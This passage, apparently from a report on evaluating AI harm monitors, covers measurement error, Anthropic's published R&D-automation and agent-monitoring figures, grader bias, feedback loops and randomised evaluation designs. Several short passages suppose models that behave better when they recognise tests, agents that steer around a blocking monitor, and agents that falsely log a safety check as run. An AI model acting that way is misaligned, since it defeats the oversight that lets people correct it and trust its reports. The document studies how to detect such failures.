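Errors of this kind often appear as a sudden step in the data, so it helps to know when the system producing the data changed. Outsiders could link the flu errors to changes in Google's search service because Google had announced those changes on a public blog. An AI developer could publish a dated list of changes to its logging, grading and disclosure rules alongside its incident figures. Gradual changes are harder to spot, and if logging changes at the same time as a major model release, a step might reflect the new model, the new logging or both.

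### When the system behaves differently under observation

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models recognised tests, but they only suspect that such models behave differently in ordinary use. This possibility matters for trends because newer models may recognise more tests.

Suppose a model fails 4% of the tasks it believes are real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 70% of tests, its measured failure rate is 1.9%. If its successor recognises 95% of tests and otherwise behaves identically, the measured rate falls by 39%, to 1.15%, although the successor fails just as often in real use.

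To check whether the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the evaluator can make some tests more realistic, for instance by rebuilding them from real tasks, and see whether failures become more common. More realistic tests may also be more difficult, so the comparison needs pairs of tasks that differ only in the clues that give the test away. Finding no difference is reassuring only if the model had missed the clues.

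The opposite error can also occur. A model that mistakes a real system for a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### Anthropic's figures on its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of its research Claude carries out. They show how a monitored AI can influence a single number in several ways. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figures as a way to give the public more insight into work it can't otherwise see.

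The best-known figure is the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" work at this level. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

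Anthropic took the data from internal documents and Slack messages. Three of the four routes apply because Claude may have written some of the records, Claude models rated the work, and Anthropic controlled the records and the publication.

#### What errors could do to the 26%

The hardest judgement for the grader is probably whether Claude led a piece of work or only collaborated on it. If the grader recognised all the work Claude led but also mislabelled 15% of the collaborative work as led by Claude, the true share of work led by Claude in August would be about 15%.

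Gaps in the records could have a similar effect. Agents tend to document everything they do, while people settle many things in conversation. If all the work Claude led was recorded but only half of the other work was, a recorded share of 26% would again mean a true share of about 15%.

Neither error could easily account for the whole increase. To produce 26% from mistakes alone, the grader would have had to misrate about 29% of the collaborative work in August. At that error rate, the February figure would have been below 1% only if Claude had collaborated on less than about 3.5% of the work then. It is therefore much more certain that the figure rose than that it reached 26%.

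Anthropic has an interest in the result, but it is hard to say whether it benefits more from a high or a low figure. A high figure makes Claude look capable and also supports the company's warnings about the pace of AI development.

#### What outsiders can check

Anyone can examine the scale, but outsiders can't re-rate the work because the documents are private. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. In its post, Anthropic said it planned to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its internal risk teams' and have them monitor such figures. This access was still only planned when the index appeared, so readers had to trust Anthropic's 26% figure.

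In November 2026, the research organisation METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Its main estimate is based on benchmark scores, not the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is consistent with a growing role for Claude but doesn't confirm the 26%, because the pace could double whether Claude led a tenth of the work or half of it. The scores also come from Anthropic's own version of a public index and include unreleased models, so outsiders can't recompute them.

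In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. In a May review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already judged that a staff survey on model use gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

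METR had far more access than the public, but readers can check only part of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

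Outside access affected at least one judgement. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A developer that sets the threshold, holds the data and decides whether the threshold has been crossed can be wrong without anyone outside noticing.

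Outside raters could check the index directly with fairly little work by reading 300 randomly chosen work records from August and 300 from February, with the dates and the model's ratings hidden. This would measure the August share to within about five percentage points. It would correct the grader's errors but not the gaps in the records.

#### A monitor that blocks one decision in 47,000

The same post describes how Anthropic monitors its research agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out. That month, the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

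Such a low rate could mean that the agents behave well, that the monitor misses a lot, or that the agents avoid the actions it blocks. Because the monitor covers every action, there are no unmonitored actions to compare the rate with.

A second system reviews the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. Business Today puts the share of flagged transcripts at one or two in 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People see about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or about one in 2,000, and these are the ones an automated system ranked as most serious.

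Planting test cases would show more about rare and serious behaviour than reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. Even if people read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found nothing wrong, the monitor could still be missing 50,000 to 100,000 problem transcripts a week.

### Changing or freezing the grader

A grader from another developer avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but will have other weaknesses. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested models' judgements in the presence of misleading cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. Accuracy on factual questions ranged from 50.5% to 97%, depending on the model and the cue. Having a second model from the same family audit the verdict recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and which auditor from another family worked best depended on the type of cue. Operators therefore have to test a new grader on their own material.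 The developer may also be unwilling to send private conversations to a competitor, which might gain from finding faults.

Freezing the grader, which means keeping the same model, instructions and settings, prevents updates to the grader from creating a false trend, but the material it grades can still change. Google ran its 2009 flu model for years with few alterations, and it kept overestimating flu as people's searches changed. A frozen grader may also become unavailable when its supplier retires the model.

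Running the old and new graders side by side on the same conversations shows how much of a change comes from the switch. In the example where the measured rate falls from 4.5% to 2.4%, suppose the old grader still has a sensitivity of 90% in the second period. It would find failures in 3.6% of the conversations, and the fall splits into two factors:

2.4 / 4.5 = (3.6 / 4.5) × (2.4 / 3.6) = 0.80 × 0.67

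The factor of 0.80 comes from the product's improvement, a true fall of 20%, and the factor of 0.67 comes from the change of grader. But if sensitivity fell because the product's failures had become subtler, both graders would find only 2.4%, and their agreement would seem to confirm the false fall of 47%.

Developers can also run old and new versions of the product at the same time. If a random 5% of users stay on the old chatbot for a month after an update, news coverage and reporting habits will affect both groups alike, so a difference in reports is more likely to come from the change in the chatbot. But a small group will experience few rare harms, and it is hard to justify keeping people on a version the developer believes is dangerous.

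### Human labels and recorded origins

An anchor sample labelled by people can expose a fall in sensitivity that two graders share. If people labelled 2,000 conversations from each period of the example, they would find about 100 failures in the first and about 80 in the second. These counts are compatible with anything from a 40% fall in the failure rate to a 7% rise. That range is too wide to confirm an improvement, but it rules out a fall of 47%.

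Human labels can't correct a false record. If an agent falsely writes that it ran a safety check, a person who reads only the transcript will probably believe it. Reviewers need the underlying files, and they should label the sample without AI suggestions, since they could otherwise adopt the model's mistakes. Someone other than the developer should draw the sample.

The monitor can show AI's influence by recording the origin of every report. A useful entry includes who or what wrote the original account, which model and version labelled it, and whether the developer chose to release it. If total reports rise from 100 to 150 while those written without AI help fall from 100 to 95, the evaluator should check the AI-assisted ones before announcing an increase. The evaluator should not simply discard those reports, because people who used AI to write a complaint may be reporting a real harm.

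Such records depend on people admitting that they used AI, and few tests show how well tracking systems work in practice. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of mechanisms such as audit logs and provenance records, which document where data came from. Many propose designs or prototypes, and fewer evaluate them in realistic use. The reviewers' agreement on which full papers to include was low at first (a kappa of 0.28), so another team might have selected somewhat different papers.

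### Outcomes the developer does not control

The strongest remedy is to check the monitor against an outcome that an independent party records. Such a check exposed the errors of Google Flu Trends. For AI, candidate outcomes include hospital admissions, insurance claims and court cases. A developer can't lower the number of admissions by changing its grader or its disclosure policy.

These records seldom mention AI, and total figures can't reliably show whether its contribution has changed. Suppose a region has 10,000 hospital admissions for self-harm a year and chatbots contributed to 100 of them. If that number doubled, total admissions would rise by 1%, but chance alone can move the yearly total by about 2% in either direction. Asking a random sample of patients the same question about chatbots every year would be more likely to detect such a change. A "yes" would show only that the patient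 had used a chatbot, so someone would still have to judge whether it contributed.

Insurers have a financial reason to check what happened before they pay a claim. But insurance claims cover only people with suitable policies, and their number would drop if insurers began to exclude losses caused by AI. Court files can contain internal company documents that no monitor would otherwise see. But they arrive years late, cases often end in private settlements, and which cases are filed depends on what lawyers think they can win. A monitor could use court files to check its older figures, but they would be of little use for early warning.

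AI is also beginning to affect these outside records, as with the medical scribe that recorded false drug use. If hospitals rely on such tools, a new version could change how often self-harm or drug use appears in their files. An evaluator using hospital data should find out when each hospital introduced or updated its scribe, and compare that hospital's figures with those of hospitals where clinicians still write the notes.

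## When acting on a warning changes the outcome

If people respond to a monitor's alarms, the outcome record can mislead an evaluator even when no developer controls it. A correct alarm that leads someone to prevent the harm looks like a false alarm in the record.

### Prevention can make a good monitor look poor

Suppose 100 escalations would occur if nobody intervened. The monitor warns of 80 and raises 40 false alarms, so its sensitivity is 80% and its precision is 67% (80 of 120). The people who receive the alarms then prevent half of the 80. The other 60 escalations occur, 40 with an alarm and 20 without one. An evaluator who compares alarms with the escalations that occurred will find a sensitivity of 67% (40 of 60) and a precision of 33% (40 of 120).

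With r for the share of these 80 that the response prevents, the general formulas are:

observed precision = true precision × (1 − r)

observed sensitivity = true sensitivity × (1 − r) / (1 − r × true sensitivity)

If the response always worked, both observed figures would be zero. An operator might then shut the monitor down because its warnings never seemed to come true, and the 80 escalations would no longer be prevented.

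The evaluator rarely knows r, but the counts set an upper limit on it. True precision can't exceed 100%, so an observed precision of 33% means that the response prevented at most two-thirds of the escalations it could have prevented. True precision is therefore between 33% and 100%, and true sensitivity is between 67% and 86%. These limits hold only if alarms don't affect which events people record.

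Hospitals have the same problem. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of software that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If doctors give high-risk patients a follow-up appointment, the software's observed precision will be too low.

### Scrutiny can make a poor monitor look good

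An alarm can also produce the evidence that seems to confirm it. For example, a harm might occur 40 times a month, with 10% of cases (4) recorded. After the monitor raises an alarm, journalists and moderators look harder, and the recorded share rises to 25% (10 cases). If the alarm is scored on whether recorded cases at least double, it counts as correct even though the amount of harm hasn't changed.

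The next table adds this effect to the first example. It assumes that scrutiny turns half of the 40 false alarms into recorded escalations.

| | No response | Prevention only | Scrutiny only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarms followed by a recorded escalation | 80 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Recorded escalations without an alarm | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Observed sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 83% | 75% |
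| Observed precision | 67% | 33% | 83% | 50% |

The two errors partly cancel in the last column, where the sensitivity of 75% is close to the true 80%. A plausible result therefore doesn't prove that the alarms had no effect.

Feng and colleagues give a medical example of self-confirmation, in which a hospital is more likely to readmit emergency patients because the software rated them high-risk.

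The effect can grow if the operator uses the results to decide where to look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The officer is more likely to visit the area with more recorded crime, and records crime only in the area visited. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually spends all their time in the second. If the areas are identical, the final split of visits depends on the starting records and chance.

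Reports from residents weaken this loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. The first area has 48% of the crime. By the model's formula, it would get 46% of the visits if residents' reports and officers' discoveries carried equal weight, but only 29% if residents' reports had a weight of 5%. An AI monitor whose analysts search wherever it last found incidents could behave the same way. Its operator should at least divide the incidents found by the hours spent searching, and track public complaints separately.

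Auditors can test for self-confirmation by searching equally hard in a random sample of months without an alarm. In the example with 40 harms a month, they would find about 10 cases in those months too.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues called this effect of a prediction on its own outcome "performative prediction" and described it mathematically in their 2020 paper of the same name. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a route recommendation, which can become wrong when many drivers follow it.

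Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when people use a model with parameters θ. They judge a model by its average error on the data it helps to produce, which they call performative risk:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

This leads to two ideas of a good model. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first one produces, so retraining returns the same model. The best model is the one with the lowest performative risk.

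A numerical version of the paper's coin-flip example shows the difference. In certain months, escalations are recorded 70% of the time if the monitor forecasts 50%, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises that rate by 2 points because it draws more scrutiny.

| Model | Forecast | Recorded frequency | Average squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Best | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

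The stable forecast is perfectly calibrated, but the best forecast has a lower error because it exaggerates, which makes the outcome more predictable. *Performative Prediction*, a review by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), calls reducing error this way "steering", as opposed to learning. It compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

Accuracy after release is the wrong goal for a monitor meant to prevent harm, because it doesn't measure harm. Suppose a 60% risk falls by 5 points for every 10 points in the published forecast, because people take precautions. A forecast of 40% would be accurate. A forecast of 100% would cut the risk to 10%, but it would be wildly inaccurate, and people would probably stop believing such forecasts. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that accurate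 prediction is always possible, however predictions affect the data, but also that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

### Why retraining can spoil the next model

Operators usually retrain a model when its accuracy drops. If the drop came from successful prevention, retraining can undo the benefit.

In an invented example, AI agents with unrestricted internet access have a 30% chance of breaking into an outside system within a quarter, and other agents have a 5% chance. The monitor flags the agents with unrestricted access, and developers restrict them, which reduces their risk to 6%. The operator then trains a new model on that quarter's data, using the access each agent had before the restrictions. In the new model, agents that started with unrestricted access appear hardly more dangerous than the others.

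If restricting an agent costs $20,000, a break-in costs $400,000 and the restriction averts 80% of the loss, restricting the agent is worthwhile when the probability of a break-in without the restriction is above 6.25%. The true probability is 30%, but the retrained model estimates 6%, which is below the threshold, so the developer stops restricting agents and the risk returns to 30%. The error arises because the cost–loss rule requires the probability of harm if nobody acts, which can't be measured directly from data collected after a response.

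*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem mathematically. The first model estimates the outcome given the known facts about a case. Its replacement, trained after the first model's release, estimates the outcome given those facts and the response to the first model. Replacing the first model removes the response that the second model's estimates depend on. In one of the paper's examples, a risk score identifies a dangerous drug and doctors take patients off it. A new score based on the original prescriptions and the later outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger.

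When a model is retrained repeatedly, its forecasts can settle or swing back and forth. In the agent example, a third model trained after developers relax the restrictions would again predict the 30% risk. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is always the opposite of a confident forecast. Retraining then produces forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, and each is completely wrong. A constant forecast of one half would have a squared error of 0.25 instead of 1.

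They also proved when repeated retraining settles on a stable model. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum), and the data must not react too strongly:

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ measures the curvature of the loss, and β measures how fast the loss's slope changes with the data. Operators of AI monitors are unlikely to know ε, so the result is more useful for explaining the swings than as a test. A model that stabilizes may still do little to reduce harm.

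Liley and colleagues also showed that a better method of fitting a model can produce one that performs worse in use. Their analysis assumes that the analyst trains only on data from the latest period and ignores responses to warnings. An operator who keeps older data and records each response is in a better position, but still has to separate the effects of those responses from other changes over time.

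### Why accurate forecasts can do harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It keeps the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

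Invented survival figures, with half the patients in each group, show why the model would still look successful:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | All patients | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get it | 70% | 25% | 47.5% | 0.73 |

The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the new policy has widened the gap between the groups.

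An AI company could make a similar mistake if it stopped investigating complaints in languages where its model predicts that investigations will fail. Those complaints would go unresolved, and the forecast would seem correct.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC indicates benefit or harm. If nobody acted before and people now act on high-risk cases, a falling AUC means benefit and a rising AUC means harm. Most AI early-warning systems are probably closest to this situation. If people previously acted on every case and now act only on high-risk ones, the reverse is true. The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy that treated everyone alike, so for an AI operator, the direction of the change is only a clue.

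Their second result is that if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after people start using it, then either the decisions did not change or the changes did not affect the outcomes. If a reliability table stays perfect after launch, the evaluator should therefore check whether anyone is acting on the alarms. With few events, though, a real benefit could be too small to show up in the table.

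### Finding out what would have happened

To measure how well a monitor detects incidents, the evaluator has to know what would have happened if nobody had received the alarm. Measuring the monitor's benefit also requires knowing what happened when people did receive it.

#### Silent running

The most direct method is to run the monitor for a time without telling anyone about its alarms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such predictions private and note that they can't affect events. In the first example, a silent period would show the true sensitivity of 80% and precision of 67%. Some hospitals tested the Epic Sepsis Model this way, hiding its scores from staff.

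A silent period does not show whether the alarms are useful, because nobody acts on them. Like any forward test, it could also need to run for years to evaluate warnings of severe incidents.

#### Random release

For low-stakes alarms, the operator can release a random half at once and hold the rest for, say, two weeks. Suppose 67 of 100 held alarms and 33 of 100 released ones are followed by an escalation within that time. The monitor's precision, unaffected by any response to the alarm, is then about 67%, and releasing an alarm reduces the chance of escalation by about 34 percentage points (95% interval about 21 to 47).

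The evaluator must search for outcomes the same way in both groups, or extra scrutiny will inflate the outcome count for the released alarms. Teams that receive an alarm can also tell teams that did not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore favour trials that randomise whole groups of caregivers to have access to the model or not. A trial that randomises ten moderation teams and covers 1,000 alarms provides closer to ten independent observations than 1,000.

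#### Staggered introduction

If every team should eventually receive alarms, the operator can randomly choose when each team starts. If three of 12 teams start each quarter, the operator can compare three teams with alarms to nine without in the first quarter, and nine with alarms to three without in the third. A model release or a burst of news affects both groups, so it is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the alarms than in a simple before-and-after comparison.

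#### A record of every action

Releasing warnings at random works only if the operator knows how people responded to them. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran an early-warning system that used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to score their risk of dropping out. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no rules for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. A fall in dropouts among high-risk pupils could therefore have meant either that the scores were wrong or that the schools' help had worked.

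Other early-warning systems used in schools have better evidence. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites 2017 experimental work by Faria and colleagues suggesting that these systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure.

An AI monitor's log should record who received each alarm, when they opened it, and what they did and when. It should also include decisions to do nothing and actions that people had already planned. Without these entries, the evaluator can't tell an ignored alarm from one that led to a failed response.

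#### Events that come before the response

Some signs of a coming harm appear before anyone can respond to a warning, so the response cannot affect them. If a monitor warns that a fraud campaign is starting, the evaluator can check whether the attackers had already registered fake websites by then. Closing accounts afterwards may reduce the number of victims, but it cannot undo the registrations.

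This measures whether the monitor recognised a real threat. It gives the probability of harm only if the evaluator also knows how often such threats cause harm when nobody intervenes. The number of later attempts is a less reliable sign, because attackers may give up or try harder once defenders respond.

#### Modelling the untreated outcome

When the operator has released every alarm, the cases in which nobody acted still contain some information. But staff usually act on the most convincing alarms, so the remainder is not a fair sample. Reweighting can correct for this. In the next table, 80 of 120 alarms would come true without action:

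| | Alarms | Nobody acted | Escalations among those | Weight | Weighted alarms | Weighted escalations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong alarms | 80 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80 | 64 |
| Weak alarms | 40 | 30 | 12 | 1.33 | 40 | 16 |
| Total | 120 | 50 | 28 | | 120 | 80 |

The unweighted figure is 28 of 50, or 56%. Each weight is the number of alarms divided by the number that nobody acted on. The weighted figure is 80 of 120, or 67%, which is correct.

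The method fails if staff act on every strong alarm, because no untreated strong alarms are left to count. It also fails if staff use information that is missing from the data to decide which alarms to act on. An analyst might leave an alarm alone because a colleague said the problem was already solved. Random release avoids this second weakness.

### A test for performative effects

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, July 2026) proposes a test of whether predictions affect outcomes in a given setting. The researcher randomly assigns each case a prediction of "yes" or "no", waits for the outcomes and compares the two groups with a standard statistical test. Because the predictions are random, any difference in outcomes must come from the predictions or from chance.

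Comparing the outcomes of a real model's "yes" and "no" cases would not show whether the predictions affected those outcomes. A good model gives these answers to different kinds of cases, so the outcomes would differ even if nobody read the predictions.

The paper also estimates how many cases each group needs. With a for the outcome rate after a "no" and b for the rate after a "yes", the formula at the 5% significance level is:

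N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

If releasing an alarm cuts the rate from 67% to 33%, the expected result only just reaches significance when N is about 18. A trial of that size would miss the effect about half the time. Doubling N raises the chance of detecting it to about 80%.

Detecting small effects on rare events takes far more cases. In the earlier hypothetical monitor of 20 harm types, 2% of months had an escalation. If an alarm halved that to 1%, the formula gives about 1,140 months per group, or roughly 2,300 per group for an 80% chance of detection. With 20 harm types, the larger test would take about 19 years. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of rates that the available number of cases can't separate.

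Applying the test strictly to a monitor would also require sending alarms about randomly chosen harms, which would waste staff time and damage trust. Randomly withholding some of the monitor's own alarms is more practical, and it needs fewer cases because those alarms cover months when the risk is much higher.

The test rests on three assumptions:

- Predictions affect all kinds of cases in roughly the same way. If alarms prevent some fraud but increase the reporting of deepfakes, the two effects could cancel.
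- The outcomes are known when the researcher runs the comparison.
- The outcome labels are reliable.

A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one. It shows that the alarm changed the recorded outcome, but not whether prevention or scrutiny caused the change.

Most of the paper's evidence comes from simulated effects. Its one case study with real responses uses data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random. The case study uses an item's position on the page as the prediction and a click as the outcome. It found an effect in the men's data, but one so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. It found no effect in the women's data. The case study shows that the method runs on real data, but an item's position on a page is quite different from a warning, so the results provide little evidence of how strongly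 people react to alarms.

### When nobody may withhold a warning

Withholding an alarm is unacceptable when the delay could allow a death, a serious injury or other irreversible harm that the recipient could prevent. Such cases include credible threats of suicide or violence, child sexual abuse, and intrusions in progress. An experiment also cannot override a legal deadline for reporting an incident. Even for lesser harms, Liley and colleagues warn that people in the group without predictions lose any benefit the predictions would bring, and they call for careful ethical review.

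*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, offers a matrix that rates a prediction by how strongly it influences outcomes and how serious the consequences are. An operator could use a similar grid to decide in advance which alarms it may delay. Random delays suit alarms with mild consequences, but the operator should release all alarms with serious consequences without delay, even if the effect of a release is unknown.

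Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to use a model at all where its effects are subtle and testing them is costly or unethical. This is reasonable for a lending model that could ruin applicants, but less convincing for a warning system, because switching it off withholds every warning.

An evaluator can still gather evidence when the operator sends every serious alarm. They can check for early signs that the response could not have affected, and plant incidents to test detection without exposing anyone to harm. The operator can also warn everybody and randomise only the extra help, such as a phone call from an analyst. If the group with extra help has fewer incidents, the help makes a difference, although the trial won't show what would have happened without a warning.

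Cases near the alarm threshold are also useful. Take a monitor that sends an alarm at a probability of 20% or more:

| Forecast | Alarm | Cases | Escalations |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 18% to just under 20% | No | 400 | 76 (19%) |
| 20% to 22% | Yes | 400 | 44 (11%) |

The two groups have nearly the same risk, so the drop suggests that acting on the alarms prevented almost half of the escalations. This comparison needs hundreds of cases close to the threshold, and it gives little evidence about alarms far above it. For rare and severe events, the evaluator may have to rely on case reviews, in which an outside panel judges whether harm was imminent. These reviews can show that a particular alarm was reasonable, but they can't give a reliable rate.

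### A plan for evaluating a live monitor

An operator can combine these methods in six steps:

1. **Register the predictions.** Before launch, the operator publishes the target, the warning window, the threshold and the planned analysis. It also states which response it expects to each kind of alarm. Every forecast then goes to an outside party before its window opens, so that nobody can change it later.
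2. **Run silently.** The silent period ends after a fixed time or a fixed number of events. An independent reader sees each alarm and immediately releases any that concerns serious harm. The evaluator reports those cases separately.
3. **Release in stages.** Teams start receiving alarms in random order, and the operator randomly delays some low-stakes alarms.
4. **Log every response.** Nirujan and colleagues found that existing tools rarely connect monitoring signals with human accountability and compliance evidence. A log that links each alarm to a decision and a named person would help to close that gap.
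5. **Audit on fixed dates.** Each quarter, people label random samples of flagged and unflagged material and search equally hard for outcomes with and without alarms.
6. **Renew the validation when conditions change.** A result from one model, law or group of recipients may not hold for the next.

The last step needs conditions that the operator sets in advance:

| Change | What may no longer hold | First check |
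|---|---|---|
| A major release of the monitored AI | Error rates and early signs of harm | A new labelled sample and a review of the first month's forecasts |
| A new reporting law | The share of harms on record, and therefore calibration | Separate results for the periods before and after the law |
| New recipients or a new response | The share of harm that alarms prevent | Another staggered or randomised comparison |
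| A retrained monitor | The forecast of what happens without action | A comparison of old and new versions on randomly held alarms |

A change in logging or labelling should also trigger a new check. The comparison in the last row has to use held alarms because people are still acting on the old version's warnings. If it used released alarms, a new version that gave the same correct warnings would appear wrong whenever the response prevented the incident.

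Automatic checks between audits need the same care. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) found in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that ignoring the effect of treatment can produce too many false alarms about a model's decline. They also used simulations to examine how trusting a model too much can delay noticing that it has got worse.

The operator can then publish the results on one page. This example uses invented figures for a common, low-stakes type of fraud:

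| | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | | |
| Sensitivity | 80% (95% interval 66% to 90%) | Silent period: 40 of 50 escalations |
| Precision | 67% (53% to 78%) | Silent period: 40 of 60 alarms |
| Median lead time | 6 days | Silent period, with missed events counted as zero |
| **Calibration** | | |
| Escalations expected and observed | 54 and 50 | 200 silent forecasts |
| **Benefit** | | |
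| Escalations after held alarms | 67% | Random release: 40 of 60 |
| Escalations after released alarms | 33% | Random release: 20 of 60 |
| Reduction | 33 points (16 to 50) | Difference between the two groups |
| Cost of responding | 2 staff days per alarm | Action log |
| **Limits** | | |
| Serious alarms | Benefit not measured | The operator released all of them |
| Valid for | Current product version and reporting law | Next scheduled audit in three months |

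In this example, it takes about three released alarms and six staff days to prevent one escalation. The operator can compare that staff time with the harm from one escalation, which it couldn't do with the detection figures alone. If nobody had acted on the alarms, the benefit would be zero, even though the detection and calibration figures could be the same.
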